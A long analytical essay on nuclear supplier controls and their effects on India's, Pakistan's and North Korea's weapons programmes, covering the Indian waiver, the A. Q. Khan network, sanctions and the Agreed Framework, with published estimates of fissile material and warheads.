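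Some non-nuclear states, as well as China, have been an obstacle. They oppose both applicants, perhaps because, as Stewart and Sultan suggest, they fear that membership would legitimize the two countries' weapons. In 2024 Hibbs reported that a significant number of members, including some that officially supported India in principle, did not favour admitting either country. India applied in 2016 and was still waiting in 2026.

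NSG membership would bring India prestige and a say in the rules but probably not much extra trade. Under the waiver, India can already import reactors and fuel, and it has cooperation agreements with at least ten NSG members. A decade before Hibbs wrote, India planned 12 new power plants with American and French companies, but none had materialized by 2024. Officials in the supplier countries told him the biggest problem was India's law on liability for nuclear accidents, which differs from international practice. India's nuclear capacity has reached about 7.5 gigawatts, and the government wants 100 by 2047, according to Aris (2026), in *Global uranium market faces shortage on surging Indian NPP expansion demand*.

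### Did India come to uphold the export rules?

A country that can make its own centrifuges and missiles can also sell them, and other suppliers can't prevent that by refusing to sell to it. Supporters of the bargain therefore care a great deal about India's own export controls. India's 2005 law against the spread of weapons of mass destruction and their delivery systems also covers brokers and goods in transit. Parliament widened the controls on dual-use goods in 2010, and in 2013 the government revised its control list to match the international ones more closely. Biswas notes that the Indian list is stricter than the MTCR's in one respect, because it covers missiles of any range or payload.

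As an MTCR partner, India must also consult the other partners before selling an item that one of them has refused to supply. Nayan and Kolås consider this valuable because many Indian companies, some very small, make parts usable in missiles. If India had stayed outside the MTCR, these companies could have supplied buyers whom the partners had turned down.

It is hard to say how much of this the bargain achieved. India passed the 2005 law to carry out a 2004 Security Council resolution that applied to every state. Supporters such as Chaurasiya and Yadav describe India's earlier nonproliferation record as impeccable, and if they are right, the suppliers were partly rewarding India for continuing what it already did. The changes of 2010 and 2013 are better evidence for the supporters' case, because India made them while seeking admission to the supplier groups.

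India's behaviour as a member has also disappointed some of its backers. An official from an NSG government told Hibbs that India "has been difficult" inside the groups it had joined, but gave no details. Soon after entering the MTCR, India joined Russia in producing an advanced long-range cruise missile, and Western governments that had supported its entry criticized the project.

### Did imported fuel free uranium for bombs?

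Critics thought the suppliers had given away far too much. Cirincione wrote in *The very dangerous nuclear deal with India* that India gained the privileges of a recognized nuclear-weapon state "but with none of the responsibilities". India did not promise to stop producing fissile material for weapons, although the United States, Russia, Britain and France had declared an end to their own production and China had apparently stopped as well.

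The critics also argued that imported uranium, though restricted to safeguarded reactors, would free India's own uranium for weapons. K. Subrahmanyam, a prominent Indian strategist, openly recommended this in December 2005. He wanted India to declare as many reactors civil as it could, so that they would run on imported fuel and domestic uranium could be used to make weapon-grade plutonium.

The 2006 estimates by Mian and colleagues can be used to check the argument. The table shows demand for Indian uranium after 2014, in tonnes a year, with the reactors running at 80% of capacity. The totals and balances are calculated from those estimates.

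| | Without imports | With imports |
|---|---|---|
| Eight unsafeguarded power reactors | 338 | 338 |
| Dhruva and enrichment | 39 | 39 |
| Civil reactors that had used Indian uranium | 300 | 0 |
| Total demand | 677 | 377 |
| Balance if the mines yield 300 | −377 | −77 |
| Balance if new mining raises output to 450–500 | −227 to −177 | +73 to +123 |

India needed both imports and the new mine it planned in Andhra Pradesh to have any surplus. Together they would leave about 100 tonnes a year to spare, but the state government had not yet approved licences for the mine.

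India could use the surplus uranium to make weapon-grade plutonium in a power reactor. Fuel normally stays in a reactor long enough to build up plutonium isotopes that make weapons harder to design. Operators would have to remove the fuel after about a seventh of the usual exposure, so the reactor would need seven times as much of it. Each year, a single 220 MW reactor would use about 222 tonnes of uranium instead of 32 and produce up to 200 kg of weapon-grade plutonium, roughly six times the combined output of CIRUS and Dhruva. The extra demand of 190 tonnes exceeds the surplus, but India could reduce that demand to about 130 tonnes by using recycled uranium in its other reactors.

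India could have done this without the deal, but 190 tonnes would fuel six ordinary reactors of the same size. The government would have had to shut those reactors, or cut fuel to others, during a power shortage. Denial could no longer prevent an Indian bomb, but it kept this route to a much larger arsenal difficult until the waiver eased the limit on fuel.

Supporters replied that India did not want such an arsenal. In *Atoms for War?*, Tellis (2006) argued that India was not trying to build the largest force it could and that the deal would not affect its capacity to make weapon-grade plutonium. Some commentators thought India had conceded too much. A column in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn (2006) complained that closing CIRUS and opening other reactors to inspectors would in effect cap India's deterrent before it was adequate against China.

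Rajaraman, who wrote the 2006 estimates with three colleagues, later called the argument about freed uranium "not completely convincing". He doubted that the refuelling machines at the power reactors could work fast enough, although the joint paper had described the method as feasible. The large breeder reactor that India was building near Madras offered an easier route to more plutonium. Together with Dhruva, it could produce 167 kg of weapon-grade plutonium a year, about five times the existing rate, while using very little fresh uranium.

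*Fissile material in South Asia and implications of US-India nuclear deal*, a July 2006 draft by critics of the deal, projected in its summary that India could increase its plutonium production from about 7 weapons' worth a year to 40 or 50, with the breeder as the most important source of the increase. India would have had the breeder with or without imported fuel. The Americans could have insisted on safeguards for the breeder and didn't, which seems a more serious fault in the deal than the fuel imports.

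### The arsenal before and after the waiver

In 2006 Mian and his co-authors estimated that India had 40 to 50 warheads and about 500 kg of weapon-grade plutonium, enough for roughly 100 warheads. Rajaraman put the plutonium stock at 648 kg in early 2008. Most of the difference comes from a higher estimate of CIRUS's past production, since the two reactors were adding only about 32 kg a year.

The plutonium surge the critics feared depended mainly on the breeder, which was due to start in 2010. India's breeders have often been delayed, and workers did not begin loading this one's core until March 2024. By then CIRUS had closed, and Dhruva was the only reactor dedicated to making weapons plutonium, at about 23 kg a year.

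Published estimates of the arsenal had nevertheless reached roughly 170 to 180 warheads by the mid-2020s, almost four times the 2006 number. The average increase of about seven a year was close to the rate of production before the deal and far below the 40 or 50 weapons a year in the 2006 projection. On Rajaraman's assumptions, CIRUS and Dhruva would have produced enough plutonium for about 200 warheads by 2025, so India could have built the whole arsenal without any freed uranium. This is only a rough check, because outside analysts base their warhead counts partly on plutonium estimates and the two sets of numbers are therefore not independent.

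India's much larger stock of plutonium from power reactors shows no obvious jump either. Rajaraman estimated that India had separated between 3.7 and 7.5 tonnes of it by 2008, depending on how well the reprocessing plants worked. South Asian Voices' *Addressing South Asia's Fissile Material Conundrum* gives an estimate of 6.58 tonnes for January 2017, which is within that range. Such plutonium is less suitable for weapons but still usable, and the deal left India's existing stock outside safeguards.

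Uranium enrichment has expanded more clearly. In 2006 Mian and his co-authors put India's capacity at about 4,100 separative work units (the standard measure of enrichment effort) a year. In January 2007 David Albright and Susan Basu, cited by Rajaraman, estimated about 9,600 for the main plant and expected it to reach 20,000 to 30,000 within a few years. According to the Institute for Science and International Security (2015), by the end of 2014 India had perhaps 150 kg of weapon-grade uranium for thermonuclear weapons and several hundred kilograms of highly enriched uranium for submarine reactors. South Asian Voices' *Reactors Reprocessing Centrifuges India's Enduring Embrace of Fissile Material* reports that India also planned another centrifuge plant, to be kept outside safeguards and available for military use. But a plant with a capacity of 25,000 separative work units a year needs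 only about 30 tonnes of natural uranium annually, roughly a tenth of what India was mining before the waiver.

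## Pakistan: a target that became a supplier

Pakistan began its bomb programme before India's first test. In December 1971 it lost a war with India, and East Pakistan became Bangladesh. Kerr and Nikitin (2016) write in *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons* that this defeat probably led to the government's secret decision a month later to build nuclear weapons. India's 1974 test made the work more urgent. Pakistan had much less industry than India and no counterpart to CIRUS, the reactor that gave India plutonium outside safeguards. Its only power reactor, a Canadian one at Karachi, was open to inspectors.

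### A cancelled plant and stolen designs

Pakistan first tried to obtain plutonium. France agreed to build it a reprocessing plant at Chashma under IAEA safeguards. The United States feared that Pakistan would use the plant for weapons and pressed France to withdraw. France did so in 1978, but by then Pakistan had a second project.

A. Q. Khan had worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, the British, Dutch and West German enrichment company. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with stolen centrifuge designs and a good idea of which European firms made the parts. The firms' names were probably as useful as the designs, because suppliers' control lists covered centrifuges but few of their parts and materials. Pakistani buyers could order many of these legally. They bought steel tubes in the Netherlands, vacuum valves in Switzerland and inverters in Britain. (An inverter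 supplies the high-frequency current that keeps a centrifuge's motor at a steady speed.) Britain began controlling inverter exports in 1978, after a member of parliament asked about the sales, but a shipment had already gone out.

Pakistan's intelligence service later described this buying in a report that Kerr and Nikitin quote. According to the report, Pakistan had no industrial base and "had to buy each and every bit of material" secretly, through cover companies at home and abroad.

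An American intelligence memorandum of December 1978 noted that the enrichment plant at Kahuta was under construction but still lacked key components. A scientist from the programme said that it was finished by the end of 1980. Khan claimed that it first produced highly enriched uranium in 1983, about seven years after his laboratory opened. He liked to advertise his achievements, but Kerr and Nikitin find some support for the date, including an IAEA report that he was offering centrifuge technology to Libya in 1984. Union Carbide's analysts had expected a non-industrial country with outside help to take longer than seven years, so supplier denial doesn't seem to have delayed Pakistan's centrifuge programme much.

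The French cancellation may have done more to slow Pakistan's plutonium program. The country's first plutonium production reactor, at Khushab, started up only in 1998, and a small reprocessing plant near Islamabad began work between 2000 and 2002. The cancellation probably explains some of that delay, but it can't explain all of it, because Pakistan had no sizeable supply of unsafeguarded spent fuel to reprocess until Khushab started.

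China helped with both routes. According to a 2001 US Defense Department report, China supplied nuclear material and expertise and gave "critical assistance" in building Pakistan's facilities. In the 1990s it helped with a plutonium production reactor, and a Chinese company sold Pakistan ring magnets, which go into centrifuge bearings. By 1983, American intelligence suspected that China had also passed on weapon design information. Khan claimed in letters that became public in 2009 that China had given Pakistan 50 kg of weapon-grade uranium, enough for two or three bombs. China has never confirmed this.

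China was not in the NSG then and had its own reason to help, since a nuclear-armed Pakistan would keep India preoccupied. In 1996, after the magnet sale became known, China promised the United States not to assist unsafeguarded nuclear facilities. By then, Pakistan had been able to build a bomb for about a decade.

### Sanctions that came and went

In April 1979 President Carter cut off most American aid to Pakistan under a law that penalized countries for importing enrichment technology without full safeguards. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the United States needed to send weapons to the Afghan resistance through Pakistan. Congress let President Reagan waive the sanctions in 1981. Pakistan received a six-year aid package worth $3.2 billion and permission to buy 40 F-16 fighters.

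Reagan's officials argued that a better-armed Pakistan would feel less need for a bomb, which in the decision rule means a lower V, the weapon's value to the state. Pakistan accepted the aid but kept enriching uranium. In 1984 it told the United States it would produce only low-enriched uranium. Two years later the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency concluded that Pakistan had broken this pledge and had enough highly enriched uranium for at least one bomb. Most observers think Pakistan also modified its American F-16s to carry nuclear weapons.

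The Pressler Amendment of August 1985 barred aid and arms sales to Pakistan unless the president certified each year that the country did not possess a nuclear explosive device and that new aid would significantly reduce the risk of its possessing one. Presidents Reagan and George H. W. Bush made the certification every year through 1989. The wording made this easier, because a country that kept the pieces of a bomb in separate buildings could arguably claim not to possess one. A 1991 intelligence estimate described Pakistan as having components it could assemble at short notice.

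Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989, and in October 1990 Bush declined to certify that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device. The United States stopped military and financial aid and withheld F-16s that Pakistan had already paid for. The cutoff came several years after Pakistan had acquired the capability that Congress was trying to prevent, so Pakistan would have had to give up a weapon it already had to get the aid back.

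| Period | American policy | Production of bomb material | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979–81 | Aid cut off | Construction at Kahuta continued | Pakistan had no device to test |
| 1981–90 | Sanctions waived, large aid programme | Highly enriched uranium from 1983; enough capacity for one bomb a year by 1987 | None, although Pakistan had a testable device by about 1984 |
| 1990–98 | Pressler cutoff | Pause in highly enriched uranium from about 1991; other enrichment continued | None until India tested |
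| 1998–2001 | Further sanctions | Highly enriched uranium again, and plutonium | None after May 1998 |
| Since 2001 | Most nuclear sanctions lifted | Continued growth in both materials | None |

The pause in the 1990s is the best evidence that sanctions affected production. Pakistan's foreign secretary said publicly in 1992 that the country had stopped making highly enriched uranium. Outside analysts think Pakistan kept producing low-enriched uranium at Kahuta. Much of the work of making highly enriched uranium is done by that stage, so Pakistan could stockpile the material and catch up quickly later. The pause probably delayed some warheads but did not prevent many in the end.

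Sanctions may have had more influence on testing. Pakistan waited about 14 years to test after it had a device, and a test during the Afghan war would have forced Congress to act. But Pakistan still didn't test after losing the aid in 1990, so it must have had other reasons to hold back. It still needed foreign loans, and as long as India didn't test, Pakistan had little to gain by testing first.

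India tested on 11 and 13 May 1998. President Clinton offered Pakistan aid and the release of its aircraft if it did not test, but Pakistan tested on 28 and 30 May. It announced six explosions, though seismic readings suggested total yields of only about 10 kilotons on the first day and 5 on the second. India's tests had made testing more valuable to Pakistan's government, which faced intense pressure at home, and the American offer did not outweigh that.

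The new sanctions blocked much international lending to Pakistan, which was already deep in debt. Congress softened them almost at once, exempting farm exports by July because American wheat growers were about to lose a large sale. President George W. Bush lifted most of the rest after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when he needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. Washington had now set aside nuclear sanctions twice because of a war in Afghanistan, so Pakistani leaders had good reason to discount the next threat of sanctions.

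David Albright estimated that by 2015 Pakistan had made about 3,000 kg of weapon-grade uranium and 200 kg of plutonium for weapons. This would be enough for roughly 180 to 250 warheads, at 15 to 20 kg of uranium or 4 to 6 kg of plutonium each, more than the 110 to 130 analysts thought Pakistan had. The Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan's New Long-Range Missile Development* (2026) cites an estimate of about 170 warheads for 2025, nearly the same as India's.

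### Selling to the next buyer

Pakistan's centrifuge technology soon spread to other countries. Ellis (2001), in *Beyond Nonproliferation*, called this kind of trade "secondary proliferation", meaning exports from newer and often less developed suppliers. He thought traditional controls might slow it, make it more expensive or stigmatize it, but would rarely stop it. He was writing mainly about Russia, China and North Korea, but Pakistan turned out to be the clearest nuclear example.

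Khan sold centrifuge technology through much the same network he had used to buy it. His associates reached a deal with Iran in 1987 for drawings and parts, and they sold Iran more in the mid-1990s. Libya became a customer in 1997 and ordered an entire enrichment plant. It also received documents on how to build a bomb. The International Institute for Strategic Studies judged the design in them 95% complete, but Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, said important parts were missing. Khan told an associate that he had given the Libyans plans for a device that would not work.

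The sales to North Korea may have been part of a swap for missiles. *Proliferation Rings* (Braun and Chyba, 2004) describes how North Korea provided plans for its Nodong missile from about 1993 and Pakistan flew its own version, the Ghauri, in April 1998. Pakistan was short of hard currency, and also in 1998, Khan's laboratory reportedly began sending centrifuge blueprints and components to North Korea. The timing fits a barter but doesn't prove one. Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's president from 2001 to 2008, insisted that the country had bought the missiles for cash, though he conceded that Khan had sent North Korea nearly two dozen centrifuges.

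Braun and Chyba feared that such exchanges would become self-sustaining. Developing countries would supply one another with whatever each lacked, stop needing the industrial states and eventually make export controls "moot". Khan's network, however, relied on Swiss and German engineers, workshops in Turkey and South Africa, a factory in Malaysia that used European machine tools, and trading companies in Dubai. NSG members could have stopped parts of it with better enforcement at home.

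Having a willing seller didn't guarantee success either. Libya spent large sums and never got a centrifuge plant running. Iran took much longer than Pakistan to enrich uranium with similar designs. The network gave its customers a tested design and spared them years of searching for suppliers, but they still had to find engineers who could make the machines work.

### How the network ended

American and British intelligence had informants inside the network for several years before acting. In October 2003 they had a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, diverted to an Italian port, where inspectors found thousands of centrifuge parts from Malaysia bound for Libya. Libya was already negotiating over its weapons programmes and announced in December that it would give them up. It then handed over equipment and documents that pointed to Khan. Meanwhile, IAEA inspectors were tracing Iran's centrifuges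 to the same designs.

Khan confessed on Pakistani television on 4 February 2004 and said he had acted without the government's approval. Musharraf pardoned him the next day and kept him under house arrest for five years. Khan later withdrew his confession. It is hard to believe that nobody in the army noticed centrifuges leaving a laboratory under military guard, but that does not prove that the leadership ordered the sales. Pakistan answered written questions from the IAEA but never let American investigators interview Khan. The United States did not press very hard, and six weeks after the confession it announced that it would make Pakistan a "major non-NATO ally".

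Pakistan's reforms were fairly substantial on paper. A 2004 law made unlicensed exports of nuclear or biological weapons technology and missiles punishable by up to 14 years in prison. The government issued control lists modelled on those of the supplier groups in 2005 and set up a licensing office in the foreign ministry in 2007. The State Department reported in 2013 that it had no indication that Pakistan's government had supplied nuclear-weapons-related materials to anyone since the network closed.

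That is encouraging, though the network sold to Iran for more than a decade before the public learned of it. The International Institute for Strategic Studies warned in 2007 that some of Khan's associates had escaped the police and could go back into business. IANS's *US sanctions Pakistani defence firm CEO* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the United States sanctioned the head of a Pakistan-based defence company for allegedly helping Iran procure and distribute weapons, but did not mention nuclear goods in the accusation.

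### Missiles and missile factories from China

Pakistan's ballistic missile programme began in the 1980s with Chinese and North Korean help. In the early 1990s China delivered M-11 missiles, which fly a little under 300 km with a heavy warhead but could exceed the MTCR's Category I threshold with a lighter one. China had not joined the MTCR but had promised to observe its main limits. The United States imposed sanctions over the M-11 in 1991 and 1993, and lifted them both times after China gave assurances.

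American intelligence also concluded in the mid-1990s that China was helping Pakistan build a missile factory near Rawalpindi. A factory was more serious than a supply of missiles, because it could keep producing them after China stopped helping. China was not a partner in the MTCR, so the regime's ban on such sales did not bind it. In November 2000 China promised not to help other countries develop nuclear-capable ballistic missiles, and the United States waived sanctions for China's past help to Pakistan. Less than a year later, the United States sanctioned a Chinese company for supplying missile parts to Pakistan.

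Pakistan now makes solid-fuel missiles that it can move by road. The Shaheen-III has the longest range, at 2,750 km. The Ababeel has a range of 2,200 km and can carry several warheads aimed at separate targets. But Pakistan still buys missile equipment abroad. In April and September 2024, the State Department sanctioned Chinese suppliers over equipment for testing large rocket motors. The April sanctions also covered a supplier in Belarus.

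On 18 December 2024 the United States sanctioned the National Development Complex, the state body that develops Pakistan's ballistic missiles, and three other Pakistani entities that supplied it. The complex had tried to acquire missile-testing equipment and heavy vehicle chassis for launching missiles, according to the US Department of State's *U.S. Sanctions on Four Entities Contributing to Pakistan's Ballistic Missile Program* (2024). The Congressional Research Service says it is unclear whether Pakistan obtained the equipment. Jaffery (2025) considered these sanctions more significant than earlier ones because they hit the missile producer directly. But they freeze property in the United States and forbid Americans to do business with the targets, and a Pakistani state missile developer is unlikely to have much US property or American business. The sanctions would matter mainly if they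 deterred foreign suppliers.

### Is Pakistan building an intercontinental missile?

The day after the sanctions, the deputy national security adviser, Jonathan Finer, said that Pakistan could eventually be able to strike the United States. Two former officials, Vipin Narang and Pranay Vaddi, wrote in June 2025 that American intelligence agencies had concluded that Pakistan was developing an intercontinental missile. The public assessment of March 2026 is more cautious. It describes such missiles as a possible result "if these trends continue", and the intelligence director, Tulsi Gabbard, told senators that Pakistan's development work "potentially could include" them, according to The Free Press Journal's *Pakistan Missiles Could Hit US*.

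Pakistan is more than 11,000 km from the United States, about four times the Shaheen-III's range. American officials have told reporters that Pakistan could take up to a decade to complete the kind of missile they fear. The public evidence for such a missile consists largely of purchases, and equipment for testing large rocket motors could also be used to develop a satellite launcher.

Pakistan denies any such aim and says its nuclear forces exist only to deter India, but its existing missiles already seem to do that. Khalid Kidwai, who used to run the nuclear force, said in 2015 that the Shaheen-III's range was meant to cover distant Indian islands, and in 2023 he claimed that Pakistan's weapons could reach all Indian territory. Zamir Akram, an adviser to the body that manages the force, argued in January 2025 that Pakistan might need more range to hit Indian missiles at bases elsewhere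 in the Indian Ocean. He also mentioned satellite launchers and anti-satellite weapons. Narang and Vaddi suspect that Pakistan wants to deter the United States from attacking its arsenal or intervening for India in a war. Public evidence does not establish Pakistan's aim, but Akram also said that Pakistan could not accept any limits on its missiles.

### The Chashma reactors

The NSG's rule on full-scope safeguards exempts agreements that a supplier had already made. When China joined the group in 2004, it had built one power reactor at Chashma and had just agreed to build a second, and the other members accepted both. Around 2010 China agreed to supply two more and said an older agreement with Pakistan covered these too. The United States objected that China had not mentioned them when it joined.

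China has not published the agreement, so outsiders can't check its claim. The NSG could do little about it because China could block any decision. The third and fourth reactors began operating in 2016 and 2017. China then built two much larger ones near Karachi, and work on a fifth at Chashma started at the end of 2024. IAEA inspectors monitor all these reactors, but not the weapons plants at Kahuta and Khushab.

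Pakistan now gets roughly a sixth of its electricity from nuclear power, a far larger share than India does. It has no waiver like India's, but China has made that matter much less.

### Pakistan's case against the Indian exception

Pakistan argues that the suppliers punish it for things they accept from India. When the United States sanctioned its missile developer, Pakistan called the decision discriminatory and accused Washington of "double standards" for waiving licences on advanced military technology for other countries, ABC News' *Pakistan denounces US sanctions on its missile program as biased* reports. Its foreign ministry also complained that Washington ignores a "much more potent missile capability" to Pakistan's east, according to The Express Tribune's *Islamabad rejects allegations over missiles* (2026). India has flight-tested the Agni V, a missile with a range of more than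 5,000 km, nearly twice that of Pakistan's Shaheen-III.

Pakistan has a good case under the text of the rules for being treated like India, which also stayed outside the NPT and used an imported civil reactor to make its first bomb. The usual reply is that A. Q. Khan, Pakistan's chief centrifuge scientist, sold the technology to three countries and India's scientists did not. This was a strong reason to treat the two differently in 2008, four years after Khan's confession. It weakens with each year that Pakistan keeps its exports under control, and the suppliers have never said how long that record must be.

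The exception has also given Pakistan an argument for building more weapons. Khalid Banuri, an official in the body that manages Pakistan's nuclear forces, said in 2011 that the Indian–American deal was one of the developments forcing Pakistan to adjust the size and quality of its arsenal. Pakistan would probably have expanded its forces anyway, given India's stronger army. In 2009 Pakistan also began blocking talks in Geneva on the fissile material treaty that India had promised to support. It cited India's larger stocks and new access to nuclear trade.

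## North Korea: a frozen programme, then sanctions

Unlike India and Pakistan, North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985. The Soviet Union had made membership a condition of selling it power reactors, but collapsed before delivering any. By then North Korea was running its own reactor, which was much better suited to producing plutonium than electricity.

### A reactor from published designs

The Soviets had built North Korea a small research reactor at Yongbyon, north of Pyongyang, and trained its scientists, but neither they nor China would give it nuclear weapons. According to *North Korea's Choice* (Hecker, Lee and Braun, 2010), North Korean engineers then used declassified information about Calder Hall, a 1950s British reactor that made both plutonium and electricity, to build a small reactor of the same type. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory,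 visited Yongbyon several times.

The reactor's design suits a country with little industry. It burns natural uranium, which North Korea mines, so the country did not need an enrichment plant, and it uses graphite in place of heavy water. The reactor started up in 1986 with an electrical capacity of 5 MW and could make roughly 6 kg of plutonium a year, about enough for one bomb. The engineers copied the reprocessing plant from one in Belgium, whose twelve owner countries had published a great deal about how it worked. The reactor's spent fuel corrodes in air and water, which gave North Korea a civilian excuse for reprocessing it.

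Exporters had little left to withhold from North Korea's programme. They could refuse to sell graphite or reprocessing equipment, but the country made its own, and nobody could withdraw the British and Belgian publications. North Korea was also building two much larger reactors, of 50 and 200 MW, which together could have produced about 300 kg of plutonium a year.

North Korea let the IAEA into Yongbyon in 1992 and declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. The inspectors' samples indicated that it had separated plutonium several times. In March 1993 North Korea gave notice that it would leave the NPT, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. In spring 1994 it unloaded the Yongbyon reactor's 8,000 fuel rods, and the Clinton administration considered bombing the site. Former president Jimmy Carter's visit to Pyongyang led to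 negotiations instead.

### What the two sides exchanged

The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994. North Korea agreed to stop its plutonium programme and eventually dismantle it. In return it would get two light-water reactors, the standard type of modern power reactor, and fuel oil until the first reactor was ready. The United States, South Korea and Japan set up a consortium, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), to supply the reactors and the oil.

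The table shows how far each side had met its commitments by late 2002. It draws mainly on the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*.

| Commitment | Side | Position in late 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the small reactor, reprocessing and construction of the two larger reactors | North Korea | Kept, with IAEA inspectors on site |
| Stay in the NPT | North Korea | Kept until January 2003 |
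| Carry out a 1992 agreement with South Korea that ruled out enrichment | North Korea | Broken by a secret centrifuge programme |
| Account fully for past plutonium before key reactor parts arrived | North Korea | Not yet due; the United States wanted an early start |
| Two 1,000 MW reactors, the first by 2003 | United States and partners | First concrete poured in August 2002; completion unlikely before 2008 |
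| 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year | United States and partners | Mostly delivered, often late |
| Move towards normal relations | Both | Some American sanctions eased in 2000; no liaison offices |

Money caused many of the delays. *U.S./North Korean Agreement*, a report by GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, put the cost of the reactors at about $4 billion, most of which South Korea and Japan were to pay. Congress disliked the agreement and was slow to fund even the oil. By July 1999 KEDO had delivered 1.9 million tonnes of oil at a cost of about $222 million, but GAO found that shipments in the first three years had been irregular. North Korea also caused delays. In August 1998 it fired a long-range rocket over Japan, which then suspended its share of the reactor funding until October.

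Some members of Congress objected that the new reactors would also produce plutonium, enough for 65 bombs a year by one Republican committee's count. *Setting the Record Straight about Plutonium Production in North Korea* (Albright and Higgins, 2000) rejected the claim that this would leave North Korea better able to make weapons than before. Hecker and his co-authors explain that light-water reactors are much less suitable for making bombs and easier to monitor. They also run on enriched uranium, which North Korea would have had to import, whereas the reactors they were to replace needed nothing from abroad. The agreement would therefore have made it possible again for foreign suppliers to withhold something the reactors needed.

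### How much plutonium the freeze prevented

The freeze lasted about eight years. In November 2002 the CIA estimated, in a paper posted by the Federation of American Scientists, that the small reactor would make about 6 kg of plutonium a year if it restarted, and that the two larger ones would make about 275 kg a year once North Korea finished them. According to the Arms Control Association, North Korea had separated perhaps 10 kg by 1994, and the fuel rods unloaded from the small reactor contained about 25 kg more. That is about 35 kg in the reactor's first eight years, or a little over 4 kg a year, which is less than the CIA's estimate for a restart.

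Nobody knows when North Korea would have completed the larger reactors, so the last two rows of this table are illustrative. They divide the CIA's 275 kg between the two reactors in proportion to their size.

| Reactors running without a freeze | Plutonium by the end of 2002 | Bombs, at 6 kg each |
|---|---|---|
| Small reactor, at its earlier average | 35 kg | 6 |
| Small reactor, at 6 kg a year | 48 kg | 8 |
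| The same, plus the 50 MW reactor for three years | 213 kg | about 35 |
| Small reactor at 6 kg a year, plus both larger reactors for two years | 598 kg | about 100 |

Thomas Hubbard, a former US ambassador to South Korea, said in 2003 that North Korea could have had as many as 100 weapons by then without the agreement. That is possible but seems high. North Korea would have had to finish both large reactors by about the end of 2000 and run them well, during a decade in which it lost most of its Soviet-bloc aid, its industry collapsed and it suffered a famine. The small reactor alone would probably have yielded enough plutonium for six to eight bombs.

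The freeze left North Korea with the plutonium it already had. An American team packed the spent fuel rods for storage, but the rods stayed in the country, and North Korea could reprocess them whenever it chose to expel the inspectors.

The freeze's lasting gain was that North Korea never resumed work on its larger reactors. By 2010 they had stood unprotected for so long that Hecker and his colleagues considered them beyond repair. At full output, they would have produced enough plutonium for about 45 bombs a year. In *Hinge Points*, Hecker (2023) estimates North Korea's whole arsenal in 2021 at perhaps 50 bombs.

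### The breakdown of 2002

North Korea had experimented with enrichment since the late 1980s and restarted the work during the freeze with about two dozen centrifuges from Pakistan's A. Q. Khan. In a November 2002 paper, the CIA said the centrifuge programme had begun about two years earlier. It said North Korea had started seeking materials in large quantities in 2001 and was building a plant that could supply two or more weapons a year, possibly by the middle of the decade.

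At a meeting in October 2002, American officials accused North Korea of running the programme, and they said afterwards that it had admitted this. North Korea denied making the admission. John Bolton, a State Department official who opposed the Agreed Framework, later wrote that the intelligence was "the hammer I had been looking for". In November KEDO decided to suspend oil deliveries. North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of December, announced its withdrawal from the NPT on 10 January 2003 and began to reprocess the stored rods.

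North Korea had clearly broken its commitment on enrichment, but the American response was badly timed. The Berggruen Institute's *We Are Teetering on the Edge of a Hinge Point* reports that in October 2002 the country had no nuclear weapons, less than a few kilograms of available plutonium and a fledgling centrifuge programme, though the CIA thought it had one or two weapons. Hecker and his co-authors call the confrontation disastrous because the United States, to punish a uranium programme that was years from producing a bomb, gave up its hold on plutonium that North Korea could turn into bombs within months.

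Later evidence supports them on the timing. Albright (2007), in *North Korea's Alleged Large-Scale Enrichment Plant*, questioned whether the big centrifuge plant existed, and the North Koreans later said they began building their Yongbyon plant only in 2009. The United States could have halted work on the reactors, which was already years behind schedule, and kept sending oil for as long as the inspectors stayed. The oil cost less than $60 million a year at 1990s prices.

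Hecker and his colleagues go further and argue that North Korea would have given up its plutonium programme if the United States had built the reactors on time. This is harder to accept, because North Korea bought centrifuges while the inspectors were still at Yongbyon, so it was at least keeping open a second route to a bomb. But the reactors were already badly late, and North Korea had some reason to doubt that they would ever be built.

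The NPT's withdrawal clause did not help much. The Security Council discussed North Korea's departure in April 2003 but took no action. China then hosted six-country talks, which produced a statement on denuclearization in September 2005. The United States imposed financial sanctions at about the same time, and the talks stalled. North Korea tested a plutonium device on 9 October 2006, but the explosion was small and only partly successful. A further agreement shut the Yongbyon reactor in 2007 but collapsed over how to verify North Korea's past production. IAEA inspectors left in April 2009 and have not been back.

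### What sanctions did to trade and to weapons

The Security Council imposed its heaviest sanctions only after North Korea had tested both nuclear weapons and intercontinental missiles.

| Date | Main new UN measures | What North Korea had just done |
|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | Ban on sales to it of nuclear and missile goods, heavy weapons and luxuries | First nuclear test |
| June 2009 | Ban on nearly all its arms exports; a panel of experts to monitor violations | Second nuclear test |
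| March and November 2016 | Limits on coal exports and bans on several minerals | Fourth and fifth nuclear tests |
| August to December 2017 | Bans on exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles; return of workers abroad; refined fuel capped at 500,000 barrels a year | Sixth and largest nuclear test; first three intercontinental missile flights |

The early measures tried to make production harder. Spector (2018), in *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*, notes that the Security Council used the MTCR's control list to define the missile goods it banned, which made the list legally binding, even on China. Chinese companies nevertheless kept supplying North Korea's missile programme. American officials mostly blamed poor enforcement in China rather than a decision by its government.

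The measures of 2016 and 2017 hit ordinary trade. South Korea's trade promotion agency estimated that North Korea's exports fell from about $2.8 billion in 2016 to less than $0.3 billion in 2018. The Bank of Korea estimated that its economy shrank by about 4% in 2018. (After January 2020 the effect of sanctions is hard to measure, because North Korea closed its own border against Covid.)

North Korea found other income by smuggling coal, which it transferred between ships at sea, and by hacking to steal cryptocurrency. The UN panel was investigating suspected thefts from 2017 to 2023 worth about $3 billion, more than the country earned from a year of exports before the 2017 sanctions. American investigators blamed North Korea for the theft of about $1.5 billion from a single exchange in February 2025.

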